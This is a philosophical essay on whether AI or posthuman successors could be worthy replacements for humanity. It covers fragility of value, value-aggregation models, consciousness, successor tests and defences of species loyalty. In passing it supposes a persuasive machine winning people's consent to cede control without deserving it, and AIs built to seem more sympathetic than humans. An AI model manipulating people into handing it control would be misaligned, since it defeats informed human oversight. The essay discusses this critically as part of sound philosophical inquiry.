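Yudkowsky thinks a missing part could matter enormously. In *Value is Fragile* he argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals and "metamorals" in reliable detail. Metamorals are the standards by which people criticise and revise their own morals. He doesn't claim that every omission would be fatal, only that several different ones would be. He imagines three minds that each have nearly the whole of human value:

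- One lacks boredom. It finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time.
- Another cares how it feels but not whether its feelings correspond to anything. It feels that it has made a discovery, met the perfect lover and helped a friend, and it has done none of these things.
- The last cares about everything except experience. It makes real discoveries, but it isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible.

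A strict maximiser of pleasure would not object to the first two. Most people find them bleak, which suggests that people value variety and contact with reality for their own sake.

This can look like prejudice, since it seems to require other civilisations to share human tastes. Yudkowsky replies that he would welcome a galaxy full of beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to understand. But people who imagine such a galaxy are hardly ever thinking of an unconscious machine that has turned every star system into paperclips. They usually take for granted that the galaxy's inhabitants are conscious, enjoy their lives and keep learning new things, and those requirements come from human values too.

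His thesis combines this claim about value with a prediction that the missing parts won't re-emerge on their own. Suppose an agent wants only good meals. It tries ten restaurants, finds the best, and always eats there afterward, because the likely benefit of searching further is too small to justify it. A human would eventually want somewhere new even if the food was worse. Yudkowsky regards this kind of boredom as a peculiar product of our evolution, and expects most possible minds to search only as much as is useful.

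Critics answer that curiosity and accurate beliefs are useful to almost any agent, so most successors would have both. That makes the second of Yudkowsky's minds less likely, because an agent with false beliefs about its discoveries would be bad at getting what it wanted. The argument is weaker against the first, because an agent that had learned everything useful would have no reason to keep exploring unless it enjoyed novelty for its own sake.

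*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that many people think unaligned AIs, whose goals aren't the ones their makers intended, would create little of value because they are picturing the paperclip maximiser. The evidence is a Twitter poll, so this is hard to confirm, but it's reasonable. An AI that learned from human writing might well acquire most human interests. But Yudkowsky's three minds also have most human interests, so a close resemblance to us would not be enough to answer him.

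He has also tried to name the parts that matter most, and *In Praise of Boredom* lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness. He says that without any one of them, the future would lose most of its expected value, and that we might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these three. He calls making such a list a fool's errand because human nature is so complicated. Still, the list is much less demanding than the detailed inheritance that *Value is Fragile* calls for, and it would allow successors with no sense of humor.

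### Adding and multiplying

Whether the lack of one good feature can ruin a future depends on how good features combine. The table below gives three worlds invented scores for welfare, relationships and variety. The last two columns show the sum and product of each world's scores.

| World | Welfare | Relationships | Variety | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 125 |
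| Successors who repeat one day | 100 | 5 | 0 | 105 | 0 |
| Successors with a little variety | 100 | 5 | 1 | 106 | 500 |

The successors who live the same blissful day forever easily beat the humans if we add the scores, but multiplying the scores makes their world worth nothing, because it has zero variety. A single point of variety would raise their product to 500, four times that of the human world. Multiplying therefore protects a feature against disappearing altogether, but does much less to stop it from becoming rare.

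The result changes again if there is a limit to how good each feature can be. If no score can exceed 10, the successors in the last row have a product of 10 × 5 × 1, or 50, which is lower than the humans' product. The successors would need a variety score above 2.5 to overtake them. So someone who thinks happiness has a limit has more reason to worry about a successor's other shortcomings than someone who thinks it doesn't.

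The case for multiplying starts from the way good things depend on each other. Someone with a loving family, interesting work and plenty of money may still have a poor life if she is in constant pain, because the pain spoils her enjoyment of the rest. Knowledge also seems to lose much of its value if nobody uses or thinks about it. Adding the values of good things assumes that each is independent of the others.

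But multiplying the scores gives strange results when one of them is zero. Suppose someone could make the successors who repeat one day twice as happy, or give them closer friends. The product of their scores would still be zero, so neither change would count as an improvement. Their world would also count as no better than an empty one, even though they enjoy every moment. Many people who dislike this future would find that too harsh.

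Multiplying scores also goes wrong when some are negative. A world with −5 for welfare, −5 for relationships and 5 for variety has a product of 125, the same as the human world's, even though its inhabitants are miserable and hate each other. Anyone who multiplies therefore needs a separate way to count suffering and cruelty.

A compromise would be to add the scores and then reduce the total when something important is missing. If a world without variety keeps a tenth of its value, the successors who repeat one day score 10.5, which is more than nothing but less than the human world's 15. Under this rule, Yudkowsky could be right that losing boredom would destroy most of the future's value, even if it didn't destroy all of it. How large the reduction should be depends on what people care about.

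### Why the best futures are hard to reach

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, use multiplication to argue that nearly ideal futures are a narrow target. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best one humanity could realistically achieve. They ask whether a pleasant future would usually qualify, and describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live at any one time, wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. There are no wars, and animals and digital minds suffer very little.

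Even this world could have a serious flaw that its inhabitants didn't notice. It might be far smaller than it could have been. It might treat digital minds as property, or give them full rights in a society where they soon outnumbered humans and discarded something important in human values. It might be populated by happy, free clones and lack diversity, or by happy, diverse beings engineered to obey and lack freedom. The right answers depend on moral questions that people still dispute, so Moorhouse and MacAskill think there is often no safe option that is acceptable on every reasonable view.

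They illustrate the point with a toy model. Each future gets a random score between 0 and 1 on several independent factors, with every score equally likely, and its value is the product of those scores. With five factors, the average score on each is a half, but the average future is worth only about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others is worth about 0.034, which is only about 7 per cent of the value of a future in the top thousandth, at about 0.48.

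The model's figures depend heavily on how many factors there are. With twenty, the average future would be worth about one millionth. Splitting friendship into trust and affection, and scoring them independently, would make good futures seem rarer without changing anything about the world. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* also objects that factors between 0 and 1 leave out futures that are worse than nothing, which people could easily produce. The model usefully illustrates how several moderate failures can compound, but it doesn't show how likely a good future is.

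Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that, on a view that adds up value across the universe, a nearly ideal future must use almost all the available resources in almost the best possible way. Our descendants could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. They also suspect that a few ways of using resources produce far more value than the rest, just as a few experiences seem far better than most. If so, a civilisation that filled the universe with merely good lives would still fall well short of the ideal.

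One could avoid this by setting an upper limit on how much value a civilisation can add. Perhaps the common-sense utopia already comes close to that limit. But if good and bad things count separately, more happiness can't make up for a vast civilisation's suffering once the value of its happiness is near the limit. One star system's worth of misery, spread thinly across the universe, could then keep that civilisation from being mostly great. If good and bad things instead cancel out before the limit applies, a future with a million galaxies of good things and a million galaxies of bad things that exactly balance them is worthless. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would then make that future mostly great, which is hard to believe.

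*Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out, however, that a common-sense utopia might be a tiny fraction as good as the best future and still be vastly better than the present. All the joy and discovery in it would be real. Moorhouse and MacAskill's claim is therefore much weaker than that of Yudkowsky, who expects a future without human values to be dull or empty. A successor could miss most of the value in the universe and still have a better world than ours.

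If nearly ideal futures are rare, they are rare for humans as well as for successors, so their rarity is no reason to keep humans in charge. Moorhouse and MacAskill think humanity is already living through a moral catastrophe, partly because farms keep tens of billions of animals in misery every year. The better candidate to be in charge is whichever is more likely to notice and correct its mistakes.

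### What competition might remove

A good successor would also have to stay good, and evolution may not ensure this. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) gives two reasons to doubt what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution will keep leading to good outcomes because it has already led from mindless cells to creatures with language, science and music. First, past progress may have been luck. Even if life died out early on almost every planet, the survivors on the remaining few would see a history of progress like ours. Second, even if progress was inevitable until now, the conditions that favoured conscious, playful creatures may not last.

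He describes two ways in which things could go wrong. Both involve uploading, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working model of it on a computer. In the first, uploaded people buy mental skills from specialists. Someone rents an arithmetic module to do her accounts, and later a language module to express her thoughts and an executive module to make her decisions. People who insist on doing their own thinking are less efficient, so over time they lose out. Eventually the economy may consist of modules that work together very well, none of which is conscious.

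Bostrom describes an uninhabited society, which could contain great wealth and structures far more intelligent and intricate than anything alive today, but nobody to benefit from them. He sees no fundamental moral difference between neurons and silicon, so for him the loss would be that nobody was there to benefit, not that machines had replaced biological humans.

In the other scenario, the workers remain conscious but have nothing to enjoy. Humans play, joke, dance and fall in love because these habits helped their ancestors, or at least didn't hurt them much. In a future economy, the most successful agents might do only dull, repetitive work. Suppose 99 out of 100 successors make time for music and friendship and keep their numbers steady, while the other one gives up both and copies itself, doubling its kind every year. There would be 128 workers to 99 of the others after seven years,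 and 16,384 to 99 after fourteen.

Competition might preserve some of what we value, but Bostrom doubts that we can count on it. People sing, joke and dress well partly to show off qualities that are hard to fake, and advanced beings might need to do the same. But much display in nature serves to attract mates, and beings who copied themselves would not need any. They might also prove their abilities more easily by letting an auditor inspect their minds. Besides, some displays are worthless in themselves, such as destroying one's wealth to impress a rival.

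This would be a disaster even if the happier beings survived. They might keep their property and their numbers while the workers took over everything else, but all the good lives that those other resources could have supported would be lost. The workers' success also wouldn't show that they deserved to win. If a plague killed every mammal, it would be better adapted than the mammals, but nobody would call that a good result.

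Bostrom presents both outcomes as possibilities, not predictions. That is enough for his aim, which is to undermine confidence that evolution will turn out well. His examples also rebut the argument that AI should inherit the Earth because it will be more capable. Capability determines who prevails, but a being can prevail without having anything that makes its life worth living.

His remedy is for society to tax the renting of mental modules and subsidise minds that do their own thinking and take time to enjoy themselves. But a country that did this would fall behind one that didn't, so he thinks only a "singleton" could succeed, meaning a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. If he is right, a complete description of admirable successors must include how they would govern themselves. The designers would need to consider what the successors' descendants would be like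 after a thousand generations of competition.

### Whether anyone would be there

Bostrom's first scenario and the last of Yudkowsky's three minds both lack consciousness. A world of unconscious successors is worth nothing to someone who cares only about experience. Someone with broader goals may think that a correct theory of physics or a beautiful city has value even if nobody is aware of it. She could add the value of such things to the value of consciousness, which would give the world some credit for its discoveries, or she could treat consciousness as a multiplier, so that its absence reduces everything else to zero. Multiplying seems closer to how most people think about friendship and achievement. Two programs that exchange supportive messages, for example, aren't friends in the sense that matters to us unless they are conscious.

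*Morally valuable post-human futures* objects to counting whatever satisfies a being's goals as good for it, because a paperclip maximiser would then be very happy in a universe full of paperclips. It also gives the simpler case of an electrical switch with positions labelled "pleasure" and "pain". Leaving the switch on "pleasure" does nobody any good. A signal that guides a machine's behaviour may accompany happiness, but the signal alone doesn't establish that anyone is happy.

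The essay proposes to judge other minds by their similarity to our own. Many people already think this way about animals, and find an animal's experiences easier to believe in the more it resembles a human. But the essay acknowledges that the standard has unpleasant consequences, since an American who applied it strictly would have to regard people in distant cultures as slightly less conscious than his neighbours. A commenter on the essay imagines a species that has never known love or humour. If those creatures valued experiences only for being like their own, they would dismiss some of the best things in human life. We might make the same mistake about successors whose experiences were better than ours.

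The commenter thinks we can do better by combining several kinds of evidence. A rat will work hard for electrical stimulation of certain parts of its brain. We infer that it enjoys this because it seeks more, and because what happens in its brain resembles what happens in ours when we are pleased. With digital minds, these two kinds of evidence can conflict, because such minds may act like us while working very differently inside. Language models already talk fluently about feelings, but they learned to do so from human writing, and would probably talk in much the same way whether or not they had feelings.

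A theory of consciousness would help, but the leading theories conflict on whether machines could be conscious. According to global workspace theory, a thought becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once. Engineers could build a computer that did the same. Other theorists think consciousness depends on having a body that must keep itself alive, in which case no ordinary computer could be conscious.

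Part of the dispute is about what experience is. In *How to Build Conscious Machines*, Bennett (2025) asks whether qualia, such as the redness of red or the smell of coffee, are basic ingredients of the world or more like an abstraction layer in a computer. An abstraction layer hides complicated details behind something simpler, as a folder icon hides the electrical states of a disk. If qualia are like that, researchers might one day be able to tell from a successor's workings whether it had them, but if they are basic ingredients, we might know everything about how it worked and still not know whether it felt anything.

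Copying human brains closely would be the most cautious way to create successors under such uncertainty. But it would give up many of the advantages that made successors attractive, because more efficient designs are likely to be less like human brains. Consciousness would also be only a minimum requirement, since Bostrom's joyless workers and the being that repeats one day for ever are both conscious.

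### Tests for a good successor

Daniel Faggella, who hosts a podcast on what should come after humanity, popularised the phrase "worthy successor". Samuel, in *Inside the symposium where AI researchers debate creating humanity's 'worthy successor'*, describes this as an AI so advanced that humanity would willingly cede control to it. The standard rules out a successor that takes over by force. It also depends on the successor's worth rather than its species. This fits the claim that humanity is not the centre of value, which opens The Trajectory's *Life Is Bigger Than Humanity*, an interview with the cosmologist Brian Thomas Swimme.

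Willingness is a weak test unless it is well informed. People might hand over control because they were tired, frightened or charmed, and a persuasive machine could obtain their consent without deserving it. The words "so advanced" are also troubling because the unconscious modules in Bostrom's scenarios are very advanced. If we require people to be willing for good reasons, we still need to know what those reasons are.

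Some people have proposed judging a successor by a quantity found throughout nature, such as complexity. Critics reply that these measures give bad results at the extreme. By one standard definition, random noise is maximally complex, and nobody wants a universe of noise. Defenders say they mean something richer, such as living systems that grow more complex while respecting the individuals in them. That is more appealing, but mostly because it brings back freedom and variety, which were already on the list of human values.

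Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes at length, proposed a more exact test in 2018. By his test, an AI is a good successor if he would rather hand it the universe than take a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI, meaning one that tries to do what people want. If extinction is worth 0 and a future with aligned AI is worth 100, the gamble is worth 90, so the successor's future must be worth more than 90.

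Christiano distinguishes whether an AI's welfare matters from whether it wants things that would make the universe good, two questions that are easy to confuse. Someone could have a strong duty to treat a conscious AI kindly and still have good reason not to let it run the galaxy. He also distrusts the common comparison between AIs and children, since we could equally compare AIs to corporations, and few people would be happy to see an automated PepsiCo spread across the stars in pursuit of profit. He worries that companies will be able to build AIs that seem more sympathetic than any human, which would make doubts about them look heartless.

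Even so, Christiano thinks some unaligned AIs would pass. In his main example, which is deliberately far-fetched, we simulate the evolution of life on a planet like ours until a civilisation appears, then give that civilisation control. Its members would have come about much as we did, so it would be odd to assume that their future would be worthless. We could also check whether they would do the same for another civilisation if they were in our position. If every civilisation of that sort followed the plan, they would in effect swap worlds, and fewer of them would go extinct. Christiano bases this argument partly on the golden rule.

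He guessed that good successors could recover about a quarter of the value we would lose by failing to build aligned AI, but said that more thought could move the figure to zero or above 90 per cent. He preferred aligned AI even to a successor that was probably good, because aligned AI would leave people free to think longer before they gave anything up.

One reader objected that the test assumes Yudkowsky's view, because if we would be happy with what an AI did with the universe, it must share our values at some level, whether or not anybody designed it to. The reader is right that we can only judge successors by our own standards. But if those standards are broad, many unplanned successors would meet them. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how broad they are.

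Forethought, the research organisation that published Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay, has proposed an easier test for AIs that aim at whatever is really good. Handing over to them need only be better than the alternative. It would be unfair to compare the AIs with a perfect human civilisation that still had today's values, because the default future will probably be far from ideal and human values will change greatly over long periods anyway.

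A successor can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a future with aligned AI would be worth 100, the default human future 5, and the successor's future 20. The successor passes Forethought's test but fails Christiano's. Which test to use depends on what else is possible. If people could get the aligned future by waiting a little longer, settling for 20 would mean giving up 80. But if they could only choose between 5 and 20, a standard of 90 would make them reject the better option. Forethought also suggests a deal in which present values govern our part of space while distant regions go to producing as much value as possible, so that humanity need not rely entirely on either test.

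### Continuation or replacement

Suppose a successor passes every test. It is conscious, has friends, gets bored, and keeps all the standards by which people judge and improve their lives. Humanity might then seem to have grown up rather than been replaced. Whether it has depends on what must continue for humanity to survive.

Gradual enhancement is the easier case. Suppose people improve their memories in one generation and their tempers in the next, and each generation approves of the change. *Morally valuable post-human futures* treats personal identity as a matter of degree: a person is more like her self of five minutes ago than her self of five years ago, and more like either than a stranger. If the same is true of a species, humanity's survival is also a matter of degree. If each generation kept 99 per cent of the values of the one before, about 37 per cent would remain after a hundred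 generations. If the fragility of value is a real danger, it also matters which values were lost.

Approval at each step is therefore not enough. The last generation before boredom disappeared might have cared so little about variety that it saw no harm in the change. As a precaution, Bostrom suggests that someone about to alter her mind could first give trusted friends the power to reverse the alteration if it turned out to be one she would have rejected beforehand. An uploaded person could appoint an unaltered copy of herself as the judge. A civilisation that kept such a check over many generations would have a better claim to be humanity's continuation than one that merely changed slowly.

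Uploading could replace humanity all at once rather than gradually. The method Bostrom describes involves freezing the brain, slicing it, scanning the slices and rebuilding the network of neurons in a computer. Suppose that everyone alive did this on the same day, and the uploads woke up with their memories, friendships and opinions intact. An observer would see the same events whichever view of personal survival is correct. If a person survives wherever her memories and character do, nobody would have died, although *Homo sapiens* would be extinct. If she is a particular living body, everyone would have died, and ten billion new beings would have begun their lives with false memories of childhood.

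Whether an upload is the original person or a copy matters little to someone who cares about what the future contains, since uploads would love, learn and joke exactly as the originals would have. It matters far more to someone deciding whether to be scanned. Uploading may also be only the first step toward the uninhabited society Bostrom describes. An upload who rents a module to do her arithmetic is still herself, but if she also rents modules to speak and make decisions for her, she may no longer be anyone. Although each step continues from the one before, the result is worse than a clean break in which conscious, flourishing beings replaced humanity.

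An artificial mind built from scratch would be such a break. It could share all our values without sharing our descent, as an adopted child can share a family's way of life. But a successor that inherited every human value would presumably inherit people's attachment to humanity too. If it learned to care about *Homo sapiens*, it would want humans to survive and would not want to replace them. If it learned instead to care about its own kind, as humans care about theirs, it could replace humanity contentedly, but it would not want everything that humans want.

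## Whether attachment to humanity survives reflection

Fully understanding how good a world of successors could be might end a person's attachment to humanity, but the philosopher Bernard Williams thought she could keep it without making any mistake. In *The Human Prejudice* he imagines benevolent, reasonable aliens who come to Earth and are much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much loyalty to one's own species makes a society unstable, so they propose to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Williams expects humans to split into collaborators, who accept the aliens' case on principle, and resisters, who want to defend humanity.

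He then makes the case harder by supposing that the aliens, who know our history well, might decide that our prejudices are incurable and that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. Williams doesn't claim that wise aliens would decide this, or that the collaborators would have to agree. But the collaborators have already dismissed loyalty to their species as a prejudice, so they couldn't be sure that any reluctance to disappear wasn't another prejudice of the same kind. Williams thinks the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

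Williams argues that someone who favours humans need only think that humans are important to us, not that they have a special importance in the universe, as critics of partiality often suppose. He believes there is no cosmic point of view from which anything is important or unimportant, so the critics can't appeal to one either.

Williams asks critics who say that self-awareness matters and species membership does not to explain why. If their answer is that people care about self-awareness, then people care about human beings too. When we hear that there are people in a burning building, we send all the help we can without first asking how self-aware they are. If their answer is that the universe is better with more self-awareness in it, they are relying on the cosmic point of view.

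Williams makes a similar point about suffering. Many utilitarians ask what an ideal observer would want, someone who knew about every pain in the world and cared about each one equally. Williams thinks that taking in all that pain, even for a few seconds, would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who acted on it would annihilate the planet. This argument is weaker against defenders of replacement, whose ideal observer would also take in all the happiness. But Williams's main conclusion doesn't depend on the nightmare. He says that compassion for strangers and animals is itself a human disposition, and that people extend it by reflecting as human beings, not by adopting rules from outside human life.

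If Williams is right, attachment to humanity and compassion for successors start from the same position. Reflection could still weaken either, since he accepts that people can modify their reactions to some extent. Someone might find that her compassion for possible successors mattered more to her than her loyalty to humans. Williams denies only that an authority outside human life could require her to think so.

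### Loyalty to a species and loyalty to a tribe

Racists can also ask "which side are you on?", and Williams invites the comparison by likening the resisters to Basque separatists. According to *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016), Savulescu, who proposed the principle of procreative beneficence, thinks Williams underestimates how similar favouring one's species is to racism and sexism, and ignores how arbitrary species membership is. Savulescu also objects that Williams relies on a disputed theory of reasons, similar to the Humean one. If that theory is false, the aliens might have given us a reason to disappear even if nothing we now care about supports it.

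Grau defends Williams, who offers two main differences between the human prejudice and racism. One is that racists who had to justify themselves seldom said only "he's black". They made up false claims about intelligence or character. People who favour humans don't usually rely on further claims of this sort, because "it's a human being" seems to them reason enough. Williams admits that this might only show how deep the prejudice goes. This difference also doesn't answer a racist who has no false beliefs.

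The other difference is that human victims of prejudice can answer back. A white man who thinks that the only question about black people is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced. With animals that is the only question, since they can't argue or demand a justification. This is a better reply, but it doesn't apply to intelligent successors, who could do both. Williams himself says that anyone who thought the only question about the aliens was how we should treat them would have seriously underestimated the problem.

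A stronger defence is that people can want their group to survive without caring less about outsiders, as speakers of a dying language can. Suppose a people of a hundred thousand live in one valley, and a neighbouring country shows them, correctly, that if they stopped having children, happier people could live there instead. Most of us would think it acceptable for them to refuse, and we wouldn't call them racists for it. Tribal loyalty is ugly mostly because of what tribes do to outsiders. Williams mentions coercive rhetoric, lies about differences, and violence. The people in the valley could refuse without any of these.

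Williams also observes that many people dislike group loyalty in dominant groups but accept it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. Humans now dominate the Earth, which is a good reason to be suspicious of their loyalty to each other when it affects animals. If much more capable successors existed, humans would be the weaker group.

This defence covers less than some resisters would like, because the happier people in the example don't exist yet. If they were already camped at the edge of the valley without enough to eat, refusing to share would be ordinary selfishness. Loyalty to humanity can therefore justify declining to make way for beings who don't exist yet, but it is a poor excuse for neglecting successors who already do.

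### Keeping what already has value

The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a conservative bias towards keeping what has value, even when something of greater value could replace it. Suppose a town could knock down its medieval church and build a more beautiful one on the site. Someone who values the church only for the beauty it adds to the world should welcome the plan. Cohen's conservative objects because she also values the church itself, and she would accept less value overall to keep it.

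Cohen distinguishes two ways of valuing something like this. A tourist might value a church as the particular thing it is, while a woman whose parents married there might value it because of its relation to her. Both attitudes are possible towards humanity. The second, personal attitude explains why humans especially would want humanity to continue. The first doesn't require being human, so Williams's aliens could have it too. If they did, they would have some reason to leave us here even if they could replace us with something better.

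A consequentialist, who judges actions by the value of their outcomes, can explain some of these cases without assuming bias. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) suggests that historical significance can make a thing valuable for its own sake. A new church would lack the old one's eight hundred years of history, so the exchange might lose value overall. Humanity likewise has a history that no successor could repeat. But on this account that history is one good among others, and a large enough gain in well-being would outweigh it. The article adds that people may have a stronger reason to preserve such things than to promote them, which is closer to what Cohen had in mind.

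Another objection is that conservatism turns a quirk of love into a principle. Hardly anyone would wish for a world in which they had slightly better relationships with completely different people, but perhaps this shows only that love distorts our preferences, which is fortunate but not strictly rational. *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley, 2024) gives conservatism a more modest basis. People become attached to things that are part of their lives, and breaking an attachment hurts, so there is a reason to favour a thing that somebody is attached to over a thing that nobody is.

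On Quigley's account, the reason to keep humanity would be strong now but might not last. A generation that had grown up among successors, and felt no more attached to humans than to them, would lose little if humans were replaced. Quigley's defense of keeping what we have also covers only replacements that are somewhat more valuable, whereas Shiller's successors would have much better lives than ours.

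A gradual and voluntary replacement would destroy no existing person. Everyone alive would live out their life, and they would all have died eventually anyway. To object, a conservative has to value humanity as something more than the people who make it up at any one time. Finneron-Burns thinks people do talk about humanity this way, almost as if it were a corporate body independent of its members. The idea is understandable, since an orchestra can outlive all its original players, and its audience can mind when it closes.

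### How much improvement would be enough

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) applies this kind of conservatism to humanity as a whole. He contrasts two reasons for wanting the species to last. One is that more happy people would live. The other is that humanity has final value, and that sustaining it is the appropriate response to that value. According to Mogensen, Frick thinks humanity has this value because of its unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities. Frick's view explains why most people want humanity to go on and on but don't want as many people as the Earth can support.

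Successors might have the same capacities to a higher degree. If so, they would presumably have final value too, and the reason to favour humans would be that humans already exist, rather than anything about their capacities. Valuing the Sphinx doesn't have to mean wanting more sphinxes, and someone can likewise recognise that successors would be valuable without having a reason to create them. But once successors existed, the same reasoning would protect them too. Mogensen notes that Cohen wanted his bias to cover valuable things that come into existence later, as well as existing ones.

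Neither Frick nor Cohen makes the bias absolute. Frick wants humanity to flourish, not merely to persist, and accepts that his reason for ensuring its survival would give way if our descendants' lives were not worth living. *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry 2007), a post on an academic blog, quotes Cohen telling readers not to expect him to say how much weight the bias should have when it conflicts with other truths.

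The town wouldn't demolish the old church for a slightly prettier building, but it might for a hospital that would save thousands of lives. The hospital's patients will exist whatever the town decides, and they will die without it. Replacing humanity is different because possible successors wouldn't be deprived of anything if nobody created them.

The answer depends on whether new happy lives add value. Someone who thinks they don't gives no weight to the successors' happiness, so no amount of it would outweigh humanity's final value. If she thinks they do, some finite amount would be enough. The successors described earlier, who produced 200 times as much well-being from the same resources, might well exceed that amount, though a small surviving human population could then preserve much of what she wanted to keep.

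Mogensen doubts that humanity deserves this protection. Cohen's bias is towards things that are valuable on the whole, and he would not extend it to an unjust institution with some good features. Humans have unusual gifts but are also capable of great evil and of indifference to it. Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust it would no longer be a special tragedy if humankind ended. Mogensen reads him as denying that we should value our species the way a conservative might value the Grand Canyon.

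Conservatives have a further reason for doubt, because humans destroy much of what conservatives want to keep. Over the last 500 years, mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians have gone extinct at rates at least as high as those that caused the five great mass extinctions. The losses could reach a similar size within about three hundred years. New species will eventually evolve, but this is little comfort to someone who cares about the existing ones. A conservative could reply that humans should stop causing extinctions, and that ending one more species would be a strange way to prevent them. If she became convinced that humans would never stop, she would have to weigh the loss of humanity against the loss of thousands of other species.

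### Putting a figure on humanity's extra value

In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) make what sounds like a stronger claim than Frick's. They argue that humans collectively have "absolute intrinsic value" as sentient, conscious and rational beings, so their disappearance would be a loss for the universe. They draw on the philosopher Guy Kahane, who holds that a thing is important to the extent that it contributes to the total value of its domain. If nothing beyond the Earth has value, and humans have far more value than other animals, then humans are the most significant things in the cosmos.

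Despite the word "absolute", this value gives humans little protection against replacement. Lavazza and Vilaça want to pass it on to artificial heirs if extinction threatens, and they say the heirs should at least be sentient or rational. If heirs can inherit what makes humans valuable, better heirs could presumably have more of it. Kahane's measure makes the problem worse because it depends on humans' share of the universe's total value. Humans might hold nearly all of that value today, but their share would fall to about half of one per cent if their successors had 200 times as much. Lavazza and Vilaça have a good argument for creating heirs when the alternative is nothing, but they would also need something like Cohen's bias to explain why humans should wait until then.

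Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, criticises every view on which humanity's survival has value beyond the well-being of the people who would live. He finds such views attractive at first but thinks nobody can plausibly say how large the extra value is. He compares extinction with two futures, one in which every life is barely worth living and one in which every life is barely not worth living. He assumes that people who believe in the extra value will prefer the first future to extinction, and extinction to the second. Changing one life at a time can turn the first future into the second, so at some point humanity's survival must stop being better than extinction.

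Suppose, with invented figures, that there will be 1,000 future lives, each worth either 1 or −1, and that humanity's survival is worth an extra 100.

| Lives worth 1 | Lives worth −1 | Total well-being | Total with the extra value | Better than extinction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 0 | 100 | Yes |
| 499 | 501 | −2 | 98 | Yes |
| 450 | 550 | −100 | 0 | Equally good |
| 449 | 551 | −102 | −2 | No |
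| 0 | 1,000 | −1,000 | −900 | No |

With an extra value of 100, the change comes at 450 good lives. Fanciullo would object that there is no principled reason to choose 100 over 90 or 300. A believer could avoid choosing a figure by saying that survival stops being better as soon as total well-being turns negative. But then the supposedly great value of humanity can't outweigh even the difference between one barely good life and one barely bad one.

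She could also say that some of these futures are neither better nor worse than extinction, nor exactly as good. Parfit's example is whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius. It seems wrong to rank either above the other, but if they were exactly equal, one more paper by Einstein would have put him ahead, which also seems wrong. Fanciullo replies that the futures must still become definitely worse than extinction at some point, and he thinks any choice of that point would be arbitrary too.

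Fanciullo concludes that only well-being should count. But people face the same difficulty whenever they compare things of different kinds, including suffering and happiness. Someone who thinks that suffering counts for more than happiness must say how much more, and can't easily justify a weight of 20 rather than 19. Ben, who gave human well-being five times the weight of the successors', has no special reason for choosing five. He can still be sure that a slight improvement isn't worth the end of humanity, just as a man who doesn't know the lowest price he would accept for his house can be sure that he wouldn't sell it for £10. Fanciullo's argument does count against anyone who says that humanity has immense value but refuses to say what it could outweigh.

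### Needing others to live after us

Scheffler argues from what living people care about, without assuming that humanity has any further value. His thought experiments about a doomed or infertile humanity suggest that much of what people do would lose its point if nobody came after them. Handfield's *A good exit* quotes Scheffler's conclusion that we need humanity to have a future for the idea that things matter to keep a secure place in our thinking. On this argument, reflection could strengthen a person's attachment to humanity. A woman who thought carefully about her research, trade union or home town might realise how much she was counting on people she would never meet.

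Danaher replied that human-like artificial offspring could take the place of those future people. How well they would do so depends on what a person is working on. A mathematician needs someone to understand her proofs and build on them, and artificial heirs could do both. But heirs without cells would have no use for a cancer drug, and heirs that don't eat would have no use for a grandmother's recipes.

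Better heirs might solve a mathematician's problem in a second, by a method that owed nothing to her. They would then have advanced her subject without continuing her work. Many people want to have contributed to something, as well as to know that it will flourish. This is a reason to doubt that the heirs who are best by other standards would also be best at giving present lives a point. It isn't a reason to insist on human heirs, since gifted human descendants could make her work obsolete too.

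Some of what Scheffler values is human by definition. According to Fanciullo, Scheffler's later work adds that we have reason to extend the chain of human generations, in conditions where people can flourish, whether or not we are attached to those generations. Artificial heirs could belong to that chain only if we counted them as a human generation.

It is also unclear how long the chain has to be. Handfield agrees with the philosopher Antti Kauppinen that our projects need a substantial but finite future. A researcher today may need people to keep using her results for several centuries, but it makes no obvious difference to her work whether anyone is around in a million years. If so, Scheffler's argument gives her a strong reason to oppose humanity ending next century, but hardly any reason to care if it ends in the very distant future.

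Humanity must end eventually, because the stars will go out and leave too little energy for life. James Lenman, whom Handfield quotes, compares the last generation's disappointment to that of people who had planned to have children and discover that they can't. Since some generation has to suffer this disappointment, Lenman doubts that it matters much, from an impersonal point of view, which one does.

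A natural reply to Lenman is that it matters whether a person dies tonight, even though everybody dies sometime. But someone who dies tonight loses years she would have had. If humanity ends early, the people who would have lived later are never born, so they lose nothing. A believer in the total view would still disagree with Lenman, since more centuries would contain more good lives. But successors could live good lives too, so this answer doesn't help someone who wants the lives to be human.

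Handfield gives a reason to postpone extinction that Lenman's point does not undermine. Whenever people put off extinction, they spare the generation that would otherwise have been the last. The new last generation has no complaint, because its members would not otherwise have existed. This reason is strongest for the people whose projects are at stake, and Handfield thinks it is the most powerful reason we have to prolong the species.

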